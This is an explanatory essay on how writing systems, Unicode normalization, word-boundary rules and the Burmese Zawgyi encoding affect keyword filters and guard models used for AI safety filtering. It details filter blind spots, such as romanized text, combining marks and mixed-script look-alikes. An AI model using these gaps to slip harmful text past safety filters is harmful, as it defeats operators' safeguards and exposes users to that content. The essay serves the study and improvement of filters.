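# Text Units Across Writing Systems and the Limits of Multilingual Safety Filtering

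## How safety filters read text and how scripts divide it

Safety filtering is the automatic detection and blocking of harmful text. Social networks filter what people post, and companies that run chatbots filter both users' questions and the language model's answers. A filter first divides text into units, which may be characters, words, sentences or the short strings that language models take as input. This looks easy in English because writers put spaces between words. Thai and Chinese writers don't, Vietnamese writers put spaces between syllables, and many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters. A filter designed for English-style units may therefore miss harmful text or block harmless text. Researchers have documented a wide safety gap between languages, but it is less clear how much of that gap comes from text units and how much from a shortage of training data.

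### Four places to stop an unsafe text

The simplest safety filter is a keyword filter, which looks for strings on a list. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, a customer can list up to 10,000 words or phrases of up to three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches in prompts and responses, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* describes an equivalent that also accepts regular expressions, patterns that can each match many strings.

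A keyword filter works on characters, but it often has to identify where words begin and end too. The filter in TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* matches only whole words by default. This is sensible in English, where it keeps an entry like "ass" from matching "class". Amazon's three-word limit also requires counting the words in an entry. Amazon's word filters support only English, French and Spanish, according to AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, and all three languages put spaces between words. The trained content filters in the same product support dozens of languages in their Standard tier, including Thai, Khmer and Burmese, but not Lao.

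A small trained classifier scores text instead of matching it against a list. Its developers train it on texts with labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and the operator blocks whatever scores above a threshold. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested one built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, with a default threshold of 0.5. Such models need little enough computation to run on a great deal of text. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out the content that a slower reasoning model then assesses. These classifiers read text as subword tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary that a program has learned from frequency statistics. A common word may be a single token, while a rare one is split into several.

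A guard model is a language model, separate from the assistant, that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe. In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) describe how a guard model they built for Southeast Asian languages works. A template first wraps the user's message in a task description, a list of unsafe categories and an instruction to begin the output with "safe" or "unsafe". A tokenizer cuts the result into subword tokens and replaces each token with its number in a vocabulary of 152,064 entries. The model looks up a vector of 3,584 numbers for each token and passes the vectors through 28 layers, where each token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. The model then computes a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next token and picks the most likely one. This first output token is the decision, and none of the steps involves looking for words.

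According to *SalamahBench* (2026), Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard name a harm category along with a safety label, and PolyGuard also marks whether a response is a refusal. *GLiGuard* (2026) applies the same safe-or-unsafe decision to the user's prompts before the assistant answers and to the assistant's responses afterwards.

The assistant itself can also refuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, developers have traditionally trained assistants either to help as fully as they can or to refuse outright, depending on what the safety policy allows. OpenAI has since moved towards "safe completions", where the assistant answers a risky question only in as much detail as is safe. An assistant reads subword tokens, like a guard model, but its refusal is part of the text it writes rather than a separate labelling step.

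Operators combine these defences. In one set-up in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a filter called Jev blocks a prompt if it puts the probability of harm at 0.9 or more and lets the prompt through below 0.3. In between, the assistant answers and Jev checks the answer before release. Each of the 970 test prompts therefore ends in an answer, a refusal by the assistant, a block at input or a block at output. The experimenters identify refusals by searching each response for 14 fixed patterns. Text units can thus distort the measurement as well as the filter, since a list of English refusal phrases would miss a refusal in Thai.

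### Miss rate, false alarm rate, F1 and attack success rate

Suppose a test set holds 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts, and a filter flags 80 of the unsafe ones and 10 of the safe ones. The miss rate is the share of unsafe texts that the filter labels safe, here 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe texts that it labels unsafe, here 10%. Many papers report a single score, F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe, 80 of 90) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags, 80 of 100):

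$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 80}{2 \times 80 + 10 + 20} \approx 0.84$$

F1 does not show which kind of error a filter makes. A filter that flags 90 of the unsafe prompts and 24 of the safe ones also scores 0.84, with half the misses and more than twice the false alarms. F1 also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe prompts in the test set. If the set held 1,000 safe prompts instead of 100, the original filter would make errors at the same rates, but its F1 would fall to 0.57. F1 scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, and a gap in F1 between two languages needs to be broken down by type of error. *AfriGuard* (2026) does this for African languages, splitting each guard model's shortfall into missed harm and false alarms, and finds that the balance between the two differs from model to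 model.

These measures concern the filter alone. The attack success rate (also called the jailbreak success rate) covers the whole system and is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. If the 20 missed prompts reach an assistant that refuses 15 of them and answers 5, the attack success rate is 5%, a quarter of the miss rate. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind for prompts in Bangla (Bengali), counting a harmful request only if the filter did not block the prompt and the assistant complied. Using each assistant's own classification of the prompt as the filter reduced harmful compliance by only about five percentage points. Two defences built on one model seem to share its weaknesses. In the same tests, models that classified prompts badly also tended to respond to them badly (a correlation of 0.84 over 18 combinations of model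 and written form).

Misses and false alarms also trade off against each other. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that a guard model that relies on keywords will catch many unsafe prompts but also block harmless questions that use the same words. Reporting only one of the two rates can make a useless filter look excellent. When Sabadin and colleagues ran a keyword filter on hate-speech test sentences in eleven languages, its lowest false-alarm rate was in Hindi, at 0%. The Hindi test sentences were romanized (written in Latin letters), while the Hindi entries on the keyword list were in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, so the filter could not match anything and missed 100% of the hateful sentences.

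Even if a filter works equally well in every language, chance will make some languages score better than others in a test. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, each with a true error rate of 10%. The expected gap between the best and worst measured rates was 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language and 4.6 points with 400. A gap of a few points in a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a filter works better in one language than another.

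### What different writing systems mark

A script is a set of characters, such as the Latin or Thai script. Microsoft's *Line and word breaking* defines a writing system as a script plus the rules for writing a language in it. These rules include how words are marked, so English and Vietnamese can share the Latin script but use spaces for different purposes. *Approaches to line breaking*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, groups writing systems by which units of text they separate.

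The largest group includes English, Russian, Arabic, Tamil, and Hindi written in Devanagari. These languages put spaces between words, though what counts as one word differs a good deal among them.

Vietnamese has spaces between syllables. The word for a university student, *sinh viên*, contains a space, so a program has to join syllables to find words. *Universal Word Segmentation* (2018) describes segmentation, the placing of boundaries between units, as practically the same task in Vietnamese as in Chinese or Japanese. The spaces still help. When the program in that study used syllables instead of single letters as its basic units, its F1 score for finding Vietnamese words rose from 82.8 to 87.6, and training time fell from 572 seconds to 218. Tibetan also separates syllables, using a small mark called a tsheg.

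Whole-word filters can also miss words in Korean, even though modern Korean text has spaces and W3C lists it with the languages that separate words. The groups between the spaces include grammatical particles. For example, 책 (*chaek*), "book", becomes 책을 (*chaegeul*) as the object of a verb, with no space before the particle. A filter that treats each group between spaces as a word, and has only the bare noun on its list, will not match 책을.

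Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese normally have no marks between words, so their scripts are called unsegmented. Thai, Lao and Khmer use spaces to separate phrases. A writer can mark word boundaries with an invisible character, the zero width space, which some Khmer keyboards produce when the typist presses the space bar. W3C warns that typists misplace or repeat this character because they can't see it. Where word boundaries aren't marked, a program has to work them out from rules, a dictionary or statistics. Rho (2024), in *Word Segmentation for Asian Languages*, describes this as the first step in most higher-level language processing, so a mistake here can affect later steps.

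Here is the sentence "Students read books" in seven languages.

| Language | Sentence | Pieces after splitting at spaces | One possible division into words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Students read books | 3 | Students / read / books |
| Vietnamese | Sinh viên đọc sách | 4 | Sinh viên / đọc / sách |
| Korean | 학생이 책을 읽는다 | 3 | 학생 / 이 / 책 / 을 / 읽는다 |
| Chinese | 学生读书 | 1 | 学生 / 读 / 书 |
| Japanese | 学生が本を読む | 1 | 学生 / が / 本 / を / 読む |
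| Thai | นักเรียนอ่านหนังสือ | 1 | นักเรียน / อ่าน / หนังสือ |
| Khmer | សិស្សអានសៀវភៅ | 1 | សិស្ស / អាន / សៀវភៅ |

A program that splits at spaces separates the English words correctly, cuts one Vietnamese word in two, and leaves the Korean particles attached and the last four sentences undivided. The right-hand column shows only one of several possible divisions. Chinese 读书 can be two words, "read" and "book", or a single verb meaning "to study". The Thai word for a student, นักเรียน (*nak rian*), combines an element meaning roughly "person who does" with the verb "study".

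### The argument in four steps

The case for treating text units as a safety problem has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety filters act on text units.
2. Many texts do not determine what their units are.
3. A different division of the same text can change a filter's decision.
4. Therefore some languages, and some written forms of a language (native script, romanized, or code-mixed, that is, mixed with words from another language), get weaker or more erratic filtering.

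The filters' designs establish the first premise. The second is also fairly safe, at least where the units are words. Microsoft's *Text boundaries* says that no concise definition of "word" fits all languages easily, and that conventions can differ even within one language. W3C's example is the Thai for "writing", การเขียน, which a reader may take as one word (*kānkhīan*) or two (*kān khīan*). Thai forms new words by combining existing units, and native speakers disagree about when the result has become a single word. The text alone doesn't settle such cases. According to *khammoon* (2026), a study of how to divide Thai into smaller units, segmentation standards settle them by convention.

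The third premise is where the argument could fail. For keyword filters, it follows almost directly from how matching works, and *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), which relies on word lists, names languages without spaces as a limitation of such detectors. In a well-known case from 2017, Facebook began removing posts that contained the Burmese word *kalar*, which nationalists in Myanmar used as a slur against Muslims. The same letters occur in the Burmese words for chair (*kalar htaing*), split pea, camel and curtain. They also occur where two unrelated words meet, as when *ku* ("cure") is followed by the question word *la*. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) reported that people lost harmless posts on many subjects, including one that asked whether doctors cure people.

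Word boundaries would have helped with some of these posts. A whole-word filter that placed a boundary between *ku* and *la* would have checked each against the list separately and found no match. For the compound meaning "chair", the result depends on the segmentation program. The filter finds no match if the program keeps the compound whole, but finds the slur if the program splits it. Facebook also removed posts in which people discussed the slur or criticized its use, and dividing the text differently would not have saved those. Allan (2017), writing in *Hard Questions* as a Facebook vice president, said the company's policy was to remove the word only when someone used it as an attack, and that it had trouble enforcing this mainly because context was hard to understand. Neither account describes how the matching worked, although one user quoted by Global Voices inferred from the removals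 that a program was comparing strings. The case makes the third premise credible for keyword filters, but it gives no error rate.

The premise is much less certain for guard models. A guard model combines information from all its tokens over many layers, so it may well reach the same decision when a sentence is divided differently. If it usually does, text units matter little wherever a guard model makes the decision.

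Some languages clearly get weaker filtering, but it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the way their scripts divide text. In Shan and Yang's tests, Llama Guard caught 59% of unsafe prompts in English but 50% in the multilingual set, and OpenAI's moderation service fell from 60% to 29%. But Llama Guard was trained mainly on English data, so it would probably do worse in other languages even if they all had spaces between words. Developers can also create a gap when they build the training set. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the risk that if a script appears there mostly in attacks, a classifier may learn to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. The wording of the test prompts also matters, and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) includes a five-point scale for how obviously harmful an English prompt looks.

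A lack of word marks does not by itself give a language the worst filtering, at least when the guard model was trained on plenty of text in that language. Mandarin has no word marks and Arabic does, yet Sabadin and colleagues found that the larger of the two Qwen3Guard models they tested missed 24% of implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or profanity) in Mandarin and 63% in Arabic. PolyGuard missed 6% in Mandarin and 16% in Arabic. The test sentences were not translations of one another, though, so some of the difference may come from the sentences themselves.

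Kabir and colleagues presented the same Bangla prompts in three written forms. Six language models acting as classifiers labelled 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script, 49.1% when code-mixed and 63.4% when romanized. Differences in meaning can't explain the increase. But romanization gives the model different tokens and also a form of Bangla that it has probably seen less often in training, and either or both could explain the increase. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to keep the language, script and wording fixed and change only where the text is divided.

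## Characters, combining marks and competing encodings

### Code points and grapheme clusters

Before a filter can divide a text into words, it has to read the characters, which computers store as numbers. Unicode, the standard used for nearly all current text, assigns a number called a code point to each character it encodes. People write code points in base 16 after "U+", so the Thai letter ก (*k*) is U+0E01. A keyword filter compares the sequences of code points in a post with those in its list.

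Readers may see several code points as one character, because many code points are combining marks, such as vowel signs and accents, which attach to a preceding letter. A grapheme cluster is one or more code points that Unicode treats as a single user-perceived character. The Unicode Consortium (2026), which maintains the standard, describes clusters as a best-effort approximation, because what counts as one character can vary with language and task. All but the last row of this table use the Consortium's examples. The legacy rules are an older version that it keeps for compatibility.

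| Text | Code points | Number of code points | Clusters, current rules | Clusters, legacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g̈ | g, diaeresis | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Devanagari क्षि (*kshi*) | *ka*, virama, *ssa*, vowel sign *i* | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Thai กำ (*kam*) | *k*, vowel sign *am* | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Korean 각 (*gag*) | the whole syllable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Korean 각 (*gag*) | *g*, *a*, final *g* | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Burmese စာ (*sa*, "text") | *s*, vowel sign *aa* | 2 | 2 | 2 |

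In *kshi*, the virama removes the vowel that would normally follow *k*, and the two consonants join into one shape. One of the current rules keeps such consonants together. A program that lacks only this rule counts two clusters in *kshi*, one that uses the legacy rules counts three clusters, and one that counts code points instead gets four code points.

The current rules treat scripts differently. They attach most vowel signs to the preceding letter, but the Unicode Consortium (2025) lists several Burmese signs as exceptions, including the common *aa*, so the two code points of စာ form two clusters.

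A filter that ignores clusters can produce a match that ends in the middle of a character. The Hindi word कल (*kal*, "yesterday" or "tomorrow") has two code points, and कला (*kalā*, "art") has the same two plus a vowel sign. A filter that lists कल therefore also matches the start of कला, splitting the cluster ला. Requiring matches to end at a cluster boundary prevents this error, but the filter still needs word boundaries to avoid matching कल inside कलम (*kalam*, "pen"), where the extra letter is a cluster of its own.

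### What normalization makes equal

The two encodings of the Korean syllable look identical on screen but consist of different code points. The Vietnamese letter *ợ*, as in *chợ* ("market"), has five encodings, which the Unicode Consortium lists in its guidelines for regular expressions. It can be a single code point, *ơ* or *ọ* plus the missing mark, or a plain *o* followed by both marks in either order. A filter that compares raw code points misses any encoding that isn't on its list.

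Normalization solves this by converting different encodings of equivalent text into one standard sequence of code points. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should look the same when displayed correctly. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers variants that may look different, such as the full-width and half-width forms of Japanese katakana letters.

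The form called NFD splits each composite character into its parts and puts the marks in a fixed order. All five versions of ợ become *o*, horn, dot below. NFC goes through the same steps and then recombines the parts where it can, so all five become the single code point U+1EE3. NFKC also replaces compatibility variants with their ordinary equivalents before it recombines. (A fourth form, NFKD, does this without recombining.)

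| Two ways of encoding a text | Under NFC or NFD | Under NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese ợ as one code point or three | same | same |
| Korean 각 as one code point or three | same | same |
| Japanese *ga* in full width (ガ) or half width (ｶﾞ) | different | same |
| Thai *kam* with one vowel sign or with its two parts | different | same |
| Tamil *shri* spelled with *sha* or with *sa* | different | different |
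| Latin a and Cyrillic а | different | different |

NFKC makes more texts equal than NFC or NFD does, but it also alters them more. It turns 2⁵ into 25, and it splits the Thai vowel sign *am* in two, which changes *kam* from one cluster into two. NFC and NFD never change the number of clusters. The Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text and compares it to converting everything to lower case, which helps in some searches but discards information. It makes sense for a filter to apply NFKC to a temporary copy of the text.

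The filter's operator has to normalize the keyword list as well. Devanagari has a single code point for the letter क़ (*qa*), U+0958, but every normalization form replaces it with क plus a dot. If the filter normalizes only incoming posts, a keyword stored with the single code point can never match. Regular expressions have a similar problem. The Unicode Consortium considers it quite difficult for most full-featured engines to match equivalent sequences, and suggests converting the text to NFD and writing the patterns for that form.

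Joining two normalized texts can also produce one that isn't normalized, for instance when the first ends in a letter and the second begins with an accent. So a filter that checks a chatbot's answer in pieces as the model writes it has to normalize again at each join.

The Unicode Consortium advises that programs should always treat canonically equivalent strings as equal. A developer who tests only in English may not notice when a filter doesn't. Unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation belong to ASCII, an early set of 128 characters, and normalization leaves pure ASCII text unchanged. A filter without normalization would therefore do just as well on an English test, but would miss some Vietnamese or Korean posts.

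### Combining marks in whole-word patterns

A filter that uses regular expressions usually finds whole words with `\b`, which matches the position between a word character (`\w`) and anything else. English letters are always word characters, but in Hindi, where `\b` matches depends on which combining marks the software counts as word characters. Unicode sorts these marks mainly into nonspacing marks, such as the vowel sign ु (*u*), and spacing marks, which take up their own width, such as ा (*ā*).

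The Unicode Consortium recommends counting all combining marks as word characters, because words in many languages need them. Microsoft's .NET documentation, *character classes in regular expressions*, lists nonspacing marks as word characters, but not spacing ones. Python's standard regular expression engine counts neither. Weinberg, in *Clarify exactly what \w matches in UNICODE mode* (2015), reported that Python's word-character pattern, `\w`, seemed to cover Unicode's letters and numbers plus the underscore, and asked for clearer documentation. In 2022, Python's *gh-69929* replaced the description "most characters that can be part of a word in any language" with a definition based on alphanumeric characters.

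These definitions divide the word हिन्दी (*hindī*, "Hindi") in four different ways.

| Definition of a word character | Combining marks it includes | Pieces of हिन्दी |
|---|---|---|
| Unicode's recommendation | all | हिन्दी |
| .NET | nonspacing only | ह / न्द |
| Python | none | ह / न / द |
| .NET in ECMAScript mode (the JavaScript standard's rules) | none, and no letters outside ASCII | no pieces |

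The definitions can cause both false alarms and misses. Suppose a Hindi list contains कल (*kal*). In .NET and Python, the vowel sign at the end of कला (*kalā*, "art") isn't a word character, so there is a boundary before it and the pattern matches *kal* inside *kalā*. If the list contains कला itself, the pattern fails when a space follows the word, because neither the vowel sign nor the space is a word character and there is no boundary between them. The same pattern matches inside कलाकार (*kalākār*, "artist"), where a consonant follows the vowel sign. These aren't word segmentation problems, since Hindi puts spaces between words.

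Some older text classifiers strip accents before passing text to the model, so that "café" and "cafe" count as the same word. They usually do this by converting the text to NFD and deleting every nonspacing mark. The original uncased version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did this. In French the loss is usually small, but in many Asian scripts the same category of marks includes vowels and tones. Hindi कुल (*kul*, "total") becomes कल (*kal*), although कला keeps its vowel sign because that sign is a spacing mark. Thai ป่า ("forest") and ป้า ("aunt"), which differ only in tone, both become ปา ("throw"). Japanese かぎ (*kagi*, "key") becomes かき (*kaki*, "persimmon"), because NFD separates the mark that turns *ki* into *gi*.

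A classifier also trained on stripped text can often identify the intended word from context. It will do worst on short texts, where there is little context, and on pairs of words where only one is offensive.

### Look-alike letters from different scripts

The Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а look the same in most fonts but are different code points, and no normalization form makes them equal. A word that mixes the two scripts can therefore look like a listed word without matching it. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39, 2025) provides methods for detecting such words, designed for identifiers such as domain names, where an imitation of a familiar name can deceive people.

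One method checks whether all the characters in a string can belong to the same script. Each character $c$ has a set $A(c)$ of scripts or writing systems that use it, and the method takes the intersection of these sets over the whole string:

$$R(s) = A(c_1) \cap A(c_2) \cap \dots \cap A(c_n)$$

If no script remains, the string is mixed-script. Characters that many scripts share, such as the digit 1, have a set that contains every script, so they never make a string mixed-script. Here is how the method treats several of the Consortium's examples and one ordinary Japanese word.

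| String | What remains after the intersection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Circle" in Latin letters | Latin | single-script |
| "Circle" with a digit 1 in place of the *l* | Latin | single-script |
| A look-alike of "Circle" entirely in Cyrillic letters | Cyrillic | single-script |
| A look-alike with both Latin and Cyrillic letters | nothing | mixed-script |
| ねガ, which combines two Japanese scripts | Japanese | single-script |
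| Tシャツ ("T-shirt") | nothing | mixed-script |

Japanese normally combines several scripts, so the Consortium treats it as one writing system, and ねガ passes as single-script. Tシャツ ("T-shirt") is still mixed-script because of its Latin T, although the T isn't meant to deceive anyone. To allow for such cases, the standard defines a series of restriction levels. The strictest accepts only ASCII, and the second accepts only single-script strings. The third accepts Latin letters alongside Japanese, Chinese or Korean, so Tシャツ passes. The fourth accepts Latin with any one other script in common use except Cyrillic and Greek, which have too many letters that look like Latin ones, so the mixture of Latin and Cyrillic still fails.

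The all-Cyrillic look-alike passes the single-script test, so the standard has a second method that compares appearance. A program converts a string to NFD, removes invisible characters and replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of its shape. The result is the string's skeleton, and two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are the same. If the text includes right-to-left scripts, the program first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen.

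A content filter could compare the skeletons of words in a post with those of its keywords, but this would add false alarms. The Russian word сор ("litter") has the same skeleton as English "cop". The Consortium notes that a search for look-alikes between whole scripts is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. It also says that skeletons should not be used as a form of normalization. For example, removing invisible characters is harmless when comparing shapes, but some of them carry meaning. In Persian, one such character distinguishes the word for "names" from the word for "a letter".

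Coverage is weaker for some of the scripts where filters already have trouble with combining marks. The Consortium says that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention in collecting look-alikes. Its data also omit the two spellings of Tamil *shri* mentioned above, which look identical on some very common platforms. The standard gives no miss rates or false alarm rates for running text, so its value to a content filter is still unknown. A mixed-script word is probably a better reason to review a post than to block it.

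### Burmese in two encodings

All of these methods assume that a code point stands for the same character in every text. This assumption failed in Myanmar for more than a decade because much of the Burmese text online was in Zawgyi, a font whose encoding used the same range of code points as Unicode but assigned many of them differently.

Zawgyi's developer, Ye Myat Thu, recounted its history in Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode*. When the first Zawgyi font came out in 2006, Unicode could not yet handle the signs for *y*, *r*, *w* and *h* after a consonant. Activists and citizen journalists spread the font during the monk-led protests of 2007, and telecommunications operators adopted it when people needed news after Cyclone Nargis. The government and industry bodies set October 1, 2019 as the date for changing to Unicode. Frontier Myanmar reported an estimate that about 90% of device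 users were still using Zawgyi shortly before that date.

Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* explains that Unicode has one code point for a basic character and the font adjusts its shape, while Zawgyi has separate code points for some of the shapes. Zawgyi also lets a typist enter a vowel before or after its consonant, much as if "CAT" and "CTA" looked the same on screen. The same visible word can therefore have several encodings in Zawgyi and another in Unicode. Normalization can't reconcile them, because its tables are based on each code point's Unicode meaning.

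This affected moderation at a time when Facebook had 18 million users in Myanmar, about a third of the population. In 2018 a Facebook official acknowledged to Reuters that the company's systems had difficulty interpreting Burmese script because of the way fonts were often rendered (*Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*). This made slurs and other hate speech hard to identify. Reuters also found that Facebook's translation feature had turned a call to kill all *kalars*, the slur in the company's keyword ban, into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". That error is weak evidence about moderation because Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech, and Reuters did not report which encoding the post was in.

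To convert a post, Facebook first had to know its encoding, and nothing in the text states it. A few sequences of code points make sense in only one of the two encodings, but many are possible in both. Facebook therefore estimated which was more likely. It trained a model on public posts whose encoding it already knew, following the approach of myanmar-tools, an open-source library from Google. The model records how likely a series of code points is in each encoding. In a simple version that looks only at pairs of neighbouring code points, the evidence for Zawgyi over Unicode would be

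$$\frac{P_{\text{Zawgyi}}(c_1 \dots c_n)}{P_{\text{Unicode}}(c_1 \dots c_n)} \approx \prod_{i=2}^{n} \frac{P_{\text{Zawgyi}}(c_i \mid c_{i-1})}{P_{\text{Unicode}}(c_i \mid c_{i-1})}$$

where each factor compares how often code point $c_i$ follows $c_{i-1}$ in the two encodings. Suppose each pair favours Zawgyi by an average factor of 1.5. After two pairs the evidence is only about 2 to 1, but after twenty it is more than 3,000 to 1. This is why short texts are a problem, and Facebook reported that the brevity of many messages and comments lowered its detection accuracy. The company trained on its own posts because they are shorter and less formal than most web pages, with more slang and typing errors.

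Facebook began converting all content to Unicode for its classifiers about a year before it announced conversion for readers in 2019. Each classifier then had to learn only one encoding. Facebook also said that the variety of code points in Zawgyi had made classifiers hard to train, so conversion may have improved the training data as well as the text the classifiers later checked.

Displaying posts required another step, because a reader's phone might use either encoding. Facebook's app detected which one by measuring the width of a test string, since the same code points could form one character in one encoding and two in the other. The server then converted posts that did not match the phone's encoding. Facebook also had to convert user names, comments, video subtitles and private messages, and it had no single pipeline for all this content.

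Facebook said Google's library was much more accurate than its previous one, which had used regular expressions. It published no figures for how often the detector chose the right encoding, how often conversion damaged a text, or how much hate speech the classifiers missed before and after the change. Speaking to Frontier Myanmar, a spokesperson predicted that having all posts in Unicode would have "a big impact" on how much harmful content Facebook's tools could find.

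The effect on the miss rate is hard to infer from the design alone. A classifier that handles Burmese poorly will miss hate speech even in perfectly converted text. The detector can also introduce errors, because if it mistakes a Unicode post for Zawgyi, conversion will garble text that the classifier could have processed correctly. A rise in removals would not show that conversion had reduced the miss rate, since Facebook might have hired more reviewers or people might have posted more hate speech.

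Facebook could have tested the effect of encoding fairly easily by taking Burmese posts with known labels, encoding each in both Zawgyi and Unicode, and running the same classifier on both versions. The language, wording and visible script would have stayed the same, so any difference in the miss rate would have come from the encoding. The result would still have depended on how much of each encoding was in the classifier's training data, because a model trained mostly on Unicode would do badly on Zawgyi even if Zawgyi were just as easy to learn.

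## Word boundaries in the Unicode standard and in keyword filters

A filter can read every character correctly and still get word boundaries wrong. Keyword filters compare a text with a list in two main ways. Substring matching finds a listed string anywhere, even inside a longer word. Whole-word matching accepts the string only if there is a word boundary on each side. In an unsegmented script, the result of whole-word matching depends on where the software places boundaries, and common programs place them very differently.

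### Substring and whole-word matching

Suppose a text consists of the characters $c_1 \dots c_n$ and a listed string $w$ has $m$ characters. Let $B$ be the set of places where the program puts a word boundary, with place $i$ being the gap just before $c_i$. The conditions for a match at place $i$ are

$$\text{substring:}\quad c_i \dots c_{i+m-1} = w$$

$$\text{whole word:}\quad c_i \dots c_{i+m-1} = w, \quad i \in B \quad\text{and}\quad i+m \in B$$

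The whole-word condition is the Unicode Consortium's definition of "Whole Word Search", an option in many search-and-replace dialogs.

Every whole-word match is also a substring match. Switching from substring to whole-word matching can therefore remove false alarms and add misses, but never the reverse. The number of each depends on $B$. If the program puts a boundary in every gap, the two methods give identical results. If it puts boundaries only at the start and end of the text, whole-word matching finds a listed word only when that word is the entire text. Whole-word matching therefore misses listed words when boundaries are missing and raises false alarms when there are too many.

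The Unicode definition allows word boundaries inside a match, since listed phrases such as "drop dead" contain them. Other filters split the text into words and look up each one in the list. For single English words, this gives the same results as the Unicode definition, but in Burmese the results can differ.

### The default rules and four phrases

The Consortium publishes default rules for finding word boundaries in Unicode Standard Annex #29, most recently in version 18.0 of September 2026. A program first assigns each character to a class. For each gap between characters it then goes down an ordered list of rules and stops at the first one that applies. These are the rules that matter most for a keyword filter:

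| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| WB1, WB2 | Boundary at the start and end of the text |
| WB3d | No boundary between consecutive spaces |
| WB4 | Combining marks stay with the preceding character, and later rules ignore them |
| WB5 | No boundary between two letters |
| WB6, WB7 | No boundary on either side of an apostrophe, full stop or colon that has letters on both sides |
| WB8–WB10 | No boundary between two digits, or between a digit and a letter |
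| WB13 | No boundary between two katakana characters |
| WB13a, WB13b | No boundary between an underscore and a neighbouring letter, digit or katakana character |
| WB999 | Boundary everywhere else |

Here, "letter" means any character in the class ALetter, as well as Hebrew letters, which have their own class. ALetter excludes Chinese characters, the Japanese syllabaries hiragana and katakana, and every character that the Unicode line-breaking rules classify as "complex context", which includes the letters of Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese.

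In the English phrase "can't stop", WB1 puts a boundary before the *c*. WB5 joins *c*, *a* and *n*. The apostrophe has a letter on each side, so WB6 joins it to the *n* and WB7 joins it to the *t*. No earlier rule applies on either side of the space, so WB999 puts a boundary before and after it. WB5 joins the letters of "stop", and WB2 puts a boundary after the *p*. The resulting segments are "can't", the space and "stop".

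The Unicode Consortium uses the Korean sentence for "I live in Chicago" as an example. It contains the phrase Chicago에 산다 ("live in Chicago"), where the particle 에 means "in". Korean syllables belong to ALetter, as Latin letters do, and none of the rules checks whether two letters come from the same script. WB5 therefore joins the *o* to 에, and a whole-word search for "Chicago" fails. Spaces divide the full sentence into three pieces, but Korean standards count five words, because they treat grammatical suffixes as words. An extra rule that breaks between scripts would separate "Chicago" from its particle, but separating the Korean pronoun for "I" from its own particle takes a dictionary, because both are in Korean script. With that rule, a filter would find an English insult in a Korean sentence more reliably than a Korean insult.

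In Chinese 学生读书 ("students read books"), no character belongs to the ALetter class, so WB5, which keeps adjacent letters together, never applies. The default rule, WB999, puts a boundary between every two adjacent characters, which splits 学生 ("student") in two.

The Thai phrase อ่านหนังสือ ("read books") has eleven code points, three of which are combining marks. WB4 keeps each mark with its letter. Thai letters are not in ALetter either, so WB999 breaks the phrase at every remaining gap, leaving eight pieces, none of which is a word.

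| Phrase | Pieces under the default rules, without spaces | Words |
|---|---|---|
| can't stop | can't / stop | can't / stop |
| Chicago에 산다 | Chicago에 / 산다 | Chicago / 에 / 산다 |
| 学生读书 | 学 / 生 / 读 / 书 | 学生 / 读 / 书 |
| อ่านหนังสือ | อ่ / า / น / ห / นั / ง / สื / อ | อ่าน / หนังสือ |

Under the default Unicode rules, nearly every letter in a Thai sentence becomes a separate piece. Many web pages wrongly state that these rules leave the sentence as one long word. That does happen when a program splits at spaces, and in .NET's regular expressions, which count Thai letters and their nonspacing marks as word characters. The two results cause opposite errors in a filter. Suppose the filter's list contains หนัง (*nang*, "film"), which is also the first part of หนังสือ (*nangsue*, "book"). The table shows whether a whole-word search finds หนัง in "read books", where a match is a false alarm, and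 in ดูหนัง ("watch a film"), where it should match.

| How the program finds boundaries | Pieces of "read books" | Finds "film" in "read books" | Finds "film" in "watch a film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting at spaces | 1 | no | no |
| .NET regular expressions | 1 | no | no |
| Python regular expressions | 4 | no | yes |
| Unicode default rules | 8 | yes | yes |
| A dictionary with all these words | 2 | no | yes |

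Python gets both phrases right by luck. It doesn't count combining marks as word characters, and "watch a film" happens to have one just before หนัง.

The Consortium is aware of these problems. The annex says that reliable word boundaries in Thai, Lao, Chinese or Japanese require "dictionary lookup or other mechanisms", and compares the problem to hyphenating English. Developers don't have to use Unicode's default rules, and the Consortium expects them to adapt the rules to particular languages.

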